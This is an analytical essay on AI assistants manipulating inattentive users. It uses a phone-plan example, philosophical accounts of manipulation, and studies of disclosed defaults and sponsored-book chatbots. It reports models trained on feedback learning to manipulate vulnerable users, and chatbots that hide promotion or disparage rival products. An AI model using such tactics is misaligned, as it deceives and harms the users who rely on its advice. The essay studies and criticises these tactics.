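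Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. If every vote depended only on a score for each model, the log odds around any loop of comparisons should cancel out, apart from chance. About 4.2% of the variation failed to cancel, against the 2.5% that chance would produce on average, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the effect was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Different people asking different questions could produce the same pattern, so the votes are consistent with uneven attention but don't establish it.

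Response times might help distinguish options that are nearly equal from options whose differences are hidden. In the experiment with the tilted bars, people took about 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken revealed a little about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice revealed almost nothing. Speed is harder to interpret with an assistant, because a user who accepts the first phone plan within a second may have found the choice obvious or may not have read anything.

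In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. The users were simulated and the models are now old, so we can't tell from these experiments how common this is in current products. In a later analysis, Xing adds that feedback can be misleading even before an assistant has learned to exploit anyone. The click-trained answer could arise this way, because users who hadn't seen the exit fee clicked on the lower monthly price.

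### When the platform knows more than the user

A developer trying to find out what users want may also know things about the products that users don't. Two economic models describe what a company would do with that advantage.

In one model, a platform offers a user one of several products, and the user learns only slowly how good each one is. Some products are glossy, meaning they look better than they are, and AI lets the platform identify these before the user can. Users benefit from the AI if the gloss wears off quickly, but if it lasts, the platform does better by steering them towards glossy products, which leaves them worse off. A larger range of products increases this harm because it gives the platform more low-quality glossy products to offer.

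For a user who will leave in ten months, Plan B's low monthly price makes the plan look better than it is until they leave. Each monthly bill is low, and the £105 exit fee is charged only at the end. Feedback collected during the first nine months would therefore suggest that the recommendation was good.

*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that wants people to buy and decides how much to reveal about quality. If buyers are fully rational, the platform's best policy is to give the same badge to every product above some cutoff and describe the rest individually. It sets the cutoff as low as it can while buyers, who know what the badge covers, still trust it. The badge therefore covers some products that a fully informed buyer would reject.

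This policy works badly on people who sometimes choose the worse option. Feng and colleagues assume that buyers follow the same kind of formula as before, with equal leanings toward buying and not buying, so they choose more reliably when the difference in value is larger. A buyer who is only just willing to trust the badge then buys only half the time. The platform does better with a stricter badge, because it persuades more people even though it is awarded less often. As buyers become less rational, the platform's best policy gives them more information, or at least no less.

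The result holds even if the platform doesn't know how rational its buyers are. With a suitably strict badge, the platform earns at least 89.96% of what it could earn if it knew, whereas with the badge designed for fully rational buyers it might earn only 50%. Buyers also do at least as well under the stricter badge. But this assumes that buyers know what the badge covers and draw the right conclusion from it. Someone who skims an assistant's answer and sees the word "recommended" probably doesn't know the cutoff, which gives the platform less reason to be strict.

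Feng and colleagues also note that extra information can leave a less than fully rational user worse off, which can't happen to a fully rational one. For example, suppose a user with λ at £20 can switch to a plan that will save either £20 or £140, with equal probability. If the assistant mentions only the average saving of £80, the user switches 98% of the time and gains £78.56 on average. If it reveals the exact saving, the user still switches almost every time when the saving is £140, but only 73% of the time when it is £20, and the average gain falls to £77.25. Switching is right in both cases, so the exact figure can't improve the decision, but it makes the user more likely to turn down the plan when the saving is £20.

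This loss occurs only if the user's errors are outside their control. A rationally inattentive user who knew the new plan was cheaper in every case would switch without looking further, and the extra detail would do no harm. A developer that leaves out details for the user's own good is therefore assuming that its users can't control their errors, and choice records alone may not be enough to confirm this.

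## Testing whether the presentation bypasses or misdirects the user's reasoning

The user accepts the preselected plan A, which they would also choose if they paid more attention. But they accept it because it is preselected, and would have accepted plan B if that had been preselected instead. Many philosophers think that whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it affects a person's reasoning, even if the person ends up with the right option.

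On a common account, manipulation bypasses reason, meaning that it influences a choice without engaging the person's capacity to weigh reasons. Philosophers have understood bypassing in stricter and looser ways, and an evaluator would judge the phone-plan answers very differently depending on which reading they adopted.

### Subliminal influence

An influence literally bypasses reason if it changes a person's behaviour without involving their deliberation. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it. If a message too brief to notice could make people buy Coke, almost everyone would call that manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example but expresses doubt that such techniques work nearly that well in practice.

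This definition is too strict to be of much use for judging assistants, though, because very little else would count as manipulation. Someone facing flattery, exaggeration or a guilt trip still thinks about what to do, even if badly. The phone-plan user also reads at least one line and decides to accept, so none of the four answers is manipulative by this definition, not even the commission answer, whose developer sold the first place in what looks like advice.

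### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a less demanding version in 2019. In their view, manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. The person may deliberate, but not about what is influencing them. This definition fits framing effects well, because a patient who hears that an operation has a 90% survival rate thinks about the operation, not the wording. It also fits misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement).

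*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes this as the most influential view in the field, and recent work on AI still relies on it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user can't see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest argument that leaves people endorsing their new beliefs.

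Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people usually notice them. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. This still looks like manipulation, even though Janice may know exactly what he is doing and how.

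Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. That explains Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose intention is obvious.

For the phone plans, which answers qualify depends on what has to be hidden. If it is the effect of position, all four do, because people who take the first plan rarely notice that its position made the difference. Even the reasoned answer qualifies when its reader stops after one line. If it is the aim behind the answer, the commission answer is the clearest case, since the developer offers advice but wants a fee. The click-trained answer is harder to classify, because users don't know that clicks shaped the layout, but nobody planned to hide the exit fee. The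 words "couldn't easily" are also hard to apply, because one click would reveal the exit fee, but users have to think of clicking. The transparency test covers how much an assistant must disclose.

### Non-rational influence

A broader definition covers any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", whereas coercion interferes with their options. Janice's case clearly fits this definition because her guilt gives her father's wishes more weight than they deserve, even though she deliberates and knows what he is trying to do. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion.

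However, it also covers a lot of innocent behaviour. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet may give smokers no new information and work entirely through disgust or fear, yet few people consider it manipulative. Dressing well for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what the candidate is like day to day. Barnhill compares two uses of the smell of biscuits. People selling a house bake some before a viewing so that buyers will feel inclined to make an offer, and a bakery puts a fresh batch by an open window to draw in passers-by. The smell works non-rationally in both cases, but she considers only the house sellers manipulative.

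A broader definition of reason could count some appeals to emotion as rational. The cigarette packet might then pass the test, because fear is a sensible response to lung cancer. But an evaluator would still need to know which emotional appeals are acceptable, and that is close to the question the test was meant to answer.

People who ask for advice usually have a good reason to take what the adviser puts first. Described this way, the user responds rationally to all four phone-plan answers, although the answers may at first look like non-rational influences because being first on a list isn't itself a reason to buy a plan. In the commission case, the user trusts an adviser that doesn't deserve it, and the developer profits from the user's sound reasoning. Moti Gorin has similarly argued that manipulation in general can work through people's rational capacities as well as by bypassing them.

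### What inattention does to the bypassing test

Limited attention makes these problems worse. Someone who studied all forty contracts would think through most of the relevant questions, and an evaluator could look for the few things they missed. A user who reads one line thinks through almost none of those questions, and the assistant has already dropped thirty-eight contracts, chosen which facts to mention and ordered the other two.

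If bypassing reason means that something decisive happened outside the user's reflection, then every useful summary does it, including the reasoned answer. If it means that the user did not reflect at all, the commission answer passes the test. The same layout can also bypass one person's reasoning but not another's. Someone who usually opens the contract terms will find B's exit fee and weigh it, while someone who skims will not.

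The user's choice to leave most of the work to the assistant explains why so much happens outside their reflection, but it doesn't show whether the assistant did the work well or badly. An evaluator might defend the test by arguing that an assistant that does what it was asked to do hasn't gone behind the user's back. This defense fails because the user made the same choice before receiving the commission answer.

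### Making reasoning worse

Other philosophers ask whether an influence damages a person's reasoning, wherever it operates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes three of them. Jason Hanna describes manipulation, or at least some types of it, as intentionally using non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason.

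*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) combines this idea with bypassing. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing their capacity to reason or by "depreciating" it.

These accounts handle summaries better. The reasoned answer drops thirty-eight unsuitable plans and explains the exit fee, which leaves an inattentive user much better able to respond to the reasons that bear on their choice. It doesn't matter that the user didn't see most of the work. The click-trained and commission answers leave the same user less able to respond to those reasons.

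The preselected answer is harder to classify. The user does the right thing, so on Renzo's view the objection would have to be that they do it for the wrong reason. If they accept A because they take the tick as a recommendation from a competent adviser, that seems a good reason. If they accept it because unticking a box is a nuisance, that doesn't seem a good reason, and an evaluator would then have to ask whether the developer was counting on it.

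It is better to judge a user's choice by what their own aims give them reason to do, given the facts the assistant had available, than by the facts the user saw. This matters especially when users are inattentive. Someone who has seen only that B costs £15 a month and A costs £18 reasons correctly in choosing B, and the choice is wrong only once an exit fee they haven't seen is taken into account. An evaluator who considers only what the user knows will miss this kind of steering, because it works by limiting what the user knows.

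### Where attention ought to go

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives a more detailed account of how reasoning can go wrong. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with an ideal setting: beliefs should be true, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. He defines manipulation as the attempt to move someone further from these ideals. Philosophers often call this the trickery account, because deceiving someone about the facts is only one way to manipulate them.

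It explains many of the earlier cases well. The picture on the cigarette packet brings a smoker's fear closer to what the danger warrants, so it isn't manipulative. In Barnhill's second story about Janice, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father tells her repeatedly that this was wrong and that she should return the money, and she feels guilty and returns it. Guilt is the right response to embezzlement but not to a holiday in Brazil, which explains why only the holiday story involves manipulation.

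The most useful ideal for an assistant is Noggle's ideal for attention, which is that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. Someone can violate this norm without saying anything false, for example by raising irrelevant facts, burying relevant ones among many others, or intentionally omitting them. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that collects money for a good cause but doesn't mention that much of it goes on overheads, including large salaries for its managers.

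This norm separates the reasoned answer from the click-trained one, although every statement in both is true. Over ten months, B's lower monthly price saves the user £30, but its exit fee costs them £105. The reasoned answer draws attention to the exit fee, while the click-trained answer draws attention to the smaller saving. A user who reads one line of the click-trained answer sees the less important fact and probably comes away falsely believing that B is the cheapest plan for them.

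Brevity doesn't violate the norm, because the norm is about relevance. An ideal reader would ignore the thirty-eight unsuitable plans, so leaving them out brings the user's attention closer to the ideal. The preselected answer is roughly neutral, since it neither misdirects the user nor directs them to any relevant fact.

Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about it. If two phone plans differ only in cost, an evaluator can judge each fact's relevance by how many pounds it changes the comparison. It would be much harder to decide how prominently an assistant should mention a phone company's poor treatment of its staff. No inattentive user will attend to every relevant fact, so in practice the norm has to be that the facts that most affect the choice come first. Judging whether someone's attention has moved further from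 the ideal also requires a comparison presentation, and the user's stated criteria are again the best basis for one.

Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle uses the ideals that the influencer thinks apply to the other person. An adviser who sincerely but wrongly believes that exit fees are trivial would then be incompetent rather than manipulative. Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the adviser's beliefs would make no difference. An advantage of Noggle's version is that it treats manipulation like lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. But it is hard to apply to an assistant that may have no views about how anyone ought to reason.

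### Self-interest, pressure and mistakes

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is almost right but covers too much. In a fictional case, Dick Cheney gets George W. Bush to approve some harsh policies by flattering his image of himself as a tough decision-maker. In another, Karl Rove gets the same result by telling Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected. A president who approves torture to win votes has fallen well short of several ideals, but Barnhill doesn't think Rove has manipulated him. She therefore counts influence as manipulation only if it makes people fall short in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present case.

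Because Barnhill's condition includes the word "typically", it can cover influence that happens to benefit the person. Barnhill also describes a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, and calls this manipulation although it does him good, presumably because giving in to flattery usually doesn't. The preselected answer is similar. Taking A saves the user £75, but accepting whatever box is already ticked is generally a poor habit. An evaluator who applied Barnhill's condition strictly might therefore call the preselected answer manipulative, without yet having decided whether it is wrong.

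Another group of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but goes along to keep on good terms with her. None of the four phone-plan answers uses this kind of pressure, though an assistant that sounded hurt when a user turned down its suggestion would. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation, so an answer that applies none could still be manipulative.

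Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that pressure only works if the person acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgement. Janice, for example, cancels although she still thinks she should go. If he is right, trickery and pressure, which seem to have little in common, both get someone to make a mistake, either in what they think or feel or in failing to act on it. He developed this into the Mistake Account in a 2025 book and sets out its main elements again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

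On this account, the user's false belief that B is the cheapest plan is a mistake even if it was sensible to stop reading. The claim about pressure is less secure, because the patient in the surgery may reasonably judge that a good relationship with his doctor is worth taking the drug. He would then be giving in to pressure without acting against his better judgement.

### Manipulation without intention

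So far, the commission answer has looked worse than the click-trained one mainly because somebody meant it to sell plan B. Hanna and Renzo write about intentional influence, Gorin about deliberate failure, and Noggle about an attempt, so all three accounts involve intent. The click-trained answer's layout resulted from training on clicks, without anyone trying to sell plan B.

*Defining Manipulation* gives the example of a social media platform that wants to maximise engagement, so its AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on. The platform chose that goal, but nobody there needed to think about any particular user's weaknesses.

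One response is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Another is that it does, so the click-trained answer can't be manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people are likely to dislike both. Jessica Pepp and colleagues have suggested that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, while Sven Nyholm writes of influences that are "manipulation-like". These labels avoid a dispute about machine minds, but an evaluator can't tell from them what to look for.

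People can also manipulate others without fully intending to. Marcia Baron argues that it can be enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her little attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. If Joan can manipulate people, an evaluator needn't find a deliberate plan to conceal the exit fee before asking whether the click-trained assistant's answer is manipulative.

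### Carelessness about reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation as choosing a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person being influenced. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a show of emotion can do this, as can an argument. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true.

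He says a non-manipulative influencer meets two conditions. The method they choose reveals reasons to the other person, and they would have chosen a different method if it hadn't. Failing either condition is enough for manipulation.

Klenk supports this view with examples that the trickery account handles badly. A politician who cares nothing for the environment wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. The voters don't fall short of any ideal by accepting a good argument, but Klenk thinks she has manipulated them, because she would have used a bad one just as happily. Klenk says much the same about a cafeteria manager who promotes healthy food by where he puts it. The manager wants the pupils to eat salad and doesn't mind whether they reason about it, though he isn't trying to make them reason badly.

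The click-trained answer fails both of Klenk's conditions. It doesn't reveal the reason that matters most, and training would not have replaced it for that failure, because training selected layouts for clicks. A developer could test this by adding a layout that hides an important fact but attracts more clicks, and seeing whether training comes to favour it. If it does, nothing in the training process protects the user's ability to see their reasons. The developer can establish this without a theory about the assistant's mind.

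There are three objections to using this account on assistants.

- It condemns influences that nobody could complain about. Suppose the reasoned answer came from the same click-driven training, and won only because users happened to like explanations. Klenk would have to treat it like the politician's good arguments and call it manipulative, although it tells users exactly what they need to know.
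- Its second condition says nothing about motive. Taken literally, it covers a careful adviser whose explanation simply fails to get through, which fits badly with an account built on carelessness.
- Most charm and small talk would count. Klenk accepts this, and says that lovers and parents often manipulate without doing anything wrong. For him, an influence either is or isn't manipulation, and the context determines whether that matters. The price is that calling an assistant manipulative no longer tells anyone much about whether to object.

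Klenk also considers defining carelessness by its results, so that manipulators would be people who don't care whether the change they cause is reasonable for the other person. He rejects this definition as too demanding, since someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine needn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

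*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers machine learning systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. It identifies four things that a definition of manipulation might include.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through a person's beliefs or behaviour. For the click-trained answer, the layout affects what the user believes about the cheapest plan, that belief affects what they click, and the click produces the reward.

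An incentive alone isn't enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider intent, which a system has, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say this isn't a claim about minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. They include intent to separate systematic patterns from accidents. For example, a system trying things out during training might hide an exit fee once by chance and never do so again. Without the intent criterion, that accident would count as manipulation.

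There is no agreed way to measure intent in this sense. One proposal counts something as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. Suppose users started clicking more on answers that showed the exit fee. Further training would soon lead the assistant to show the fee, so the assistant and its training together do adapt. The finished assistant alone might keep hiding the fee indefinitely. Whether the click-trained answer involves intent therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts training as part of the system. Including it seems more sensible, because training produced the layout.

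Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it, because an influence people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Janice's case is a problem for this argument. She knows what her father is doing and doesn't welcome it, but he hasn't coerced her, because she could still go to Brazil. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness more cautiously, as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

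Harm is the last of the four. Under one definition they cite, an action harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. As with steering, the evaluator has to choose a comparison before applying this definition. With political opinions, even what counts as harm would be contentious. Some researchers avoid the question by classing all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program which orders maths exercises to help pupils learn would then be manipulative for doing what it was designed to do.

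The click-trained answer has a clear incentive behind it, conceals how it works and costs the user money, and it arguably involves intent too. But Carroll and colleagues don't offer a rule for combining these four factors, and they say there is no consensus definition of manipulation, so their analysis is more useful for organising an investigation than for deciding whether an answer is manipulative.

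For assistants that recommend things, combining Noggle's norm with Klenk's carelessness is more workable. The evaluator would ask whether the answer drew attention away from what mattered most for the choice, and whether the people or process that selected the answer took any care to prevent this. The click-trained answer is manipulative by this standard. A reasoned answer that came from click-driven training isn't, because it doesn't misdirect anyone, and neither is an honest mistake by a developer who had taken proper care. The standard is too narrow for a general definition because it leaves out guilt-tripping like that of Janice's father, but an assistant that chooses and orders phone plans can rarely do that.

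### If manipulation has no sharp boundary

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, thinks the search for a definition has failed because none exists. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with many criteria, none of them necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it comes to a typical case. Felicia Ackerman made a similar suggestion in 1995, and Barnhill finds it tempting. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by language models, also says that an action needn't have every feature on its list to count. The list includes exploiting how people process information, and stating one intention, such as helping, while pursuing another, such as selling something more expensive.

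Cohen lists ten criteria. Several of them apply fairly directly to the phone plans, and a judge might fill them in like this.

| Criterion | Reasoned answer | Preselected answer | Click-trained answer | Commission answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | To explain why A is cheaper | To get the user onto A | None about the exit fee | To sell B |
| Exploits a weakness | No | Relies on inertia | Relies on skimming | Relies on skimming |
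| Subverts rational control | No | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of transparency | Little | No reason for the tick | Exit fee out of sight | Exit fee and commission out of sight |
| Effect on the user | £75 better off than with B | £75 better off than with B | £75 worse off than with A | £75 worse off than with A |
| For the influencer's sake | No | No | Partly, to get clicks | Yes |
| Influence the user wouldn't expect | No | Little | Some | Yes |

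The commission answer is close to a typical case of manipulation, and the reasoned answer is nowhere near one. The click-trained answer is closer to the commission answer than to the preselected one. Comparing answers with typical cases also distinguishes two answers that look identical to the user, which comparing them with an alternative presentation could not do, whichever alternative we chose.

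The weakness of this approach is that its criteria have no weights. Someone who cares most about intention could put the click-trained answer well below the commission answer, while someone who cares most about the effect on users would put them level. Cohen holds that people recognise manipulation by perception, so he may not expect a formula, but this leaves two judges who see the same case differently with few grounds for argument. Noggle still defends a definition. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a written debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026, with comments from four other authors in March 2027.

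If Cohen is right, a judge can still identify clear cases and can often rank the others without deciding where manipulation begins. A regulator that needs a line can draw one for its own purposes, as Sunstein does for a legal right against manipulation, where he thinks an approximate definition is enough. Barnhill has suggested identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. In the click-trained answer, that feature is a heading about a £30 saving with a £105 fee hidden behind a link. The developer can move the fee into the first line even if people disagree about whether the old layout was manipulative.

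## Testing whether the influence is transparent

An assistant passes the transparency test if the user knows, or could easily find out, that it is influencing their choice and how. The test responds to the worry that manipulation works by staying hidden. It also lets a developer avoid arguing about what counts as manipulation by being open about its methods, and keep its layout as long as it adds a notice. But "transparent" has several meanings, and an answer can satisfy the weakest of them without the user learning anything.

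### What has to be open, and to whom

Thaler and Sunstein propose the least demanding test. In *Nudge*, they borrow a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, which bars a government from adopting any policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend to its citizens in public. They recommend it to companies too. Subliminal advertising fails the test because hardly anyone would defend it openly. But the principle doesn't require a notice at the moment of choice, so a developer that could honestly defend its ranking rule would pass even if no user had ever heard of the rule.

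*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes a distinction the philosopher Luc Bovens drew in 2009 between openness about a type of influence and openness about each instance of it. An assistant's terms of service might state that it sometimes reorders products to increase sales. A user who has read the terms knows about the practice, but can't tell whether it affected the phone plans on the screen. Bovens's standard for single instances is that a sufficiently watchful person could spot the nudge.

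*Warning* (2015), by Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, describes how a 2011 House of Lords report dealt with the same choice. The report called telling people directly about an intervention ethically preferable, but accepted that it was enough if a perceptive person could notice it, especially as fuller openness might make the intervention less effective. That is a strange reason for telling people less, because people who would resist an influence if they knew about it have a stronger interest in knowing.

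Watchfulness also works better in a cafeteria than in a chat. A diner who notices that the desserts have been moved can complain on behalf of everyone, but each user of an assistant sees only the answers it gives them. The watchful person would have to be an outside auditor, and Salvi and colleagues point out that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

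The most demanding standard is to tell the user about the influence, but that doesn't settle what to disclose. Michaelsen cites a survey of the research that found experimenters disclosing nine different things. He thinks that to counter manipulation, people need to know at least that there is an attempt to influence them and what its aim is. It also seems sensible for an assistant to disclose who is paying, since a developer might put the same plan first either to save users money or to earn a commission.

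In 2013, Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen classified nudges by whether they are transparent and by whether they work mainly on automatic behaviour or through reflection, by changing what people think about. They call a nudge transparent if the person could reasonably be expected to recognise both the intention behind it and the means used. For the phone plans, their grid might look like this.

| | Works on automatic behaviour | Works through reflection |
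|---|---|---|
| Transparent | A ticked box, with a note that the assistant ticked the cheapest plan until the move | A first line that gives the exit fee |
| Not transparent | A ticked box with no explanation | The heading "cheapest at £15 a month", with the exit fee behind a link |

Their grid helps predict what a notice can do. A notice that shows the missing fee can change the mind of someone who is thinking about the monthly price because of a heading. But when people leave a box ticked because unticking it is a nuisance, telling them why it is there doesn't make it less of a nuisance.

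### Experiments that told people about the default

Most experiments have not found that a nudge loses its power once people know about it. Bovens suspected that nudges "typically work best in the dark", in which case disclosure would protect people almost by itself.

Loewenstein and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average, to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. (The article gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) Each participant received, at random, a form with answers already ticked in favour of either comfort or prolonging life. Some read a notice about the ticked answers before they began, and others read it afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

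The researchers averaged the answers about five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Among people who hadn't yet read the notice, 46.9% chose comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% did when prolonging life was the default, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among those who had read it, 50.7% and 41.2% chose comfort, a gap of about 10 points. Among people who learned of the default only afterwards, the gap was still 11 points on the blank form.

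Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still worked when it was disclosed. The fall from 17 points to 10 looks substantial, but it may be due to chance, since Michaelsen lists the experiment among those in which disclosure had no effect on choices. The notice also told people that others had received the opposite default, which stopped them from reading the ticks as advice. An assistant's users are likely to read a tick as advice, so disclosure might weaken the assistant's default even less.

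The ticked answers did not affect responses to a more general question on the form, where more than three-quarters of participants put comfort ahead of a longer life under both defaults. People with firm views may not need protection from a default, but it is hard to know in advance who has them. When Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to 132 seriously ill patients, the default had a large effect even on the patients' general goals.

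Later experiments used real money, though usually not much. Michaelsen singles out a 2018 experiment by Hendrik Bruns and others for its comparatively high stakes. The default was to give €8 of a €10 fee to reduce carbon emissions. Telling participants about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change how much they gave. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues later pooled 19 studies in *‘Fear of the Light’?* (2023) and found that open nudges worked as well as hidden ones.

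Michaelsen found a few exceptions. In one experiment, disclosure reduced the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. In another, about fitting out a flat, it made people less likely to accept luxury extras but no less likely to accept environmentally friendly ones. In a third, a message about what other people choose was less effective at pushing participants towards a risky lottery once they knew its purpose. Michaelsen speculates that disclosure matters when a nudge conflicts with what the chooser values. If so, a notice from an assistant would mostly weaken the influences its users would object to. But this speculation rests on only three results, none of which involved much money.

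### Why a disclosed default may keep working

People may go along with a disclosed default because it is harmless. They learned what it was for and didn't mind, perhaps because it saved them trouble or seemed a sensible suggestion. But the disclosure may also have failed to protect them. They may have missed the notice, misunderstood it, or understood it without knowing how to correct for the influence, because knowing that a pre-ticked box affects them is not enough to know what they would have chosen without it.

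Several findings in Michaelsen's review suggest that many people never took in the notice. In several experiments, about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about its content. In one pair of studies, about a third of people noticed that an option was preselected, and a notice pointing this out raised the share to only about 60%. But in another study, 71% of the students noticed a default that nobody had disclosed. Open and hidden nudges may therefore have differed little in many of these experiments, which would explain why the results were so similar.

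The setting may also have discouraged resistance. In most of the experiments with real consequences, the researchers designed the default and benefited from it, often by getting participants to answer extra questions without pay. Participants recruited online depend on researchers to approve their work. One notice told participants that going along with the default would guarantee the success of the research, which sounds more like a request than a disclosure. Another notice influenced people more than the default it described.

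It is hard to claim that the notice in Loewenstein's experiment cancelled the default. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have wanted the same treatments on average, yet their answers differed by about 10 percentage points after reading the notice. If chance didn't produce the gap, about one answer in ten depended on which form the person received. It is less clear whether this harmed anyone, since a person with no settled view about feeding tubes might be no worse off with either answer.

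A developer could find out which explanation fits its own assistant by testing the notice on a bad default as well as a good one. Among users who move in ten months, it could preselect plan A for some and plan B for others, and show both groups the same notice. The notice would be protecting users if they rejected B but kept A, but not if they kept whichever plan was preselected. An experiment that tests only a good default can't distinguish these outcomes, because users would keep A in both.

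### Choosing a book with a chatbot that promotes some of them

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book, but the researchers later found they couldn't supply the books and paid the price in cash instead. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

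Participants used one of five versions:

- a search engine that listed sponsored books first on each page, without a label;
- a chatbot that showed sponsored books first in a row of suggestions but described every book neutrally;
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books;
- the same persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them;
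- a persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide what it was doing.

The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, and the researchers found no significant differences between these models. At the end, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought were promoted. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no promotion scored zero.

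| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

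Position alone had little effect. Moving from the search engine to the neutral chatbot also made no significant difference, so conversation didn't steer people until the models were promoting products. The phone-plan example assumes that position has a stronger effect, which is more plausible for contracts than for book descriptions because people enjoy browsing books.

The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from no reduction to about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about three weeks after the comparison group. The experiment makes it unlikely that labels remove most of the effect of persuasion, but it doesn't prove that they are useless.

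Part of the reason is that the chatbots played down the other books as well as praising the sponsored ones. In the unlabeled persuasion version, descriptions of unsponsored books were 55 percentage points more likely to include caveats and warnings than descriptions of sponsored books, and 42 points more likely to be flat and minimal. Of the eleven tactics the researchers tracked, these two were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The models picked their own tactics, so the association may not be causal. Still, a "Sponsored" label marks only the promoted book, so a lukewarm description of a rival looks like honest advice. In some conversations, the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

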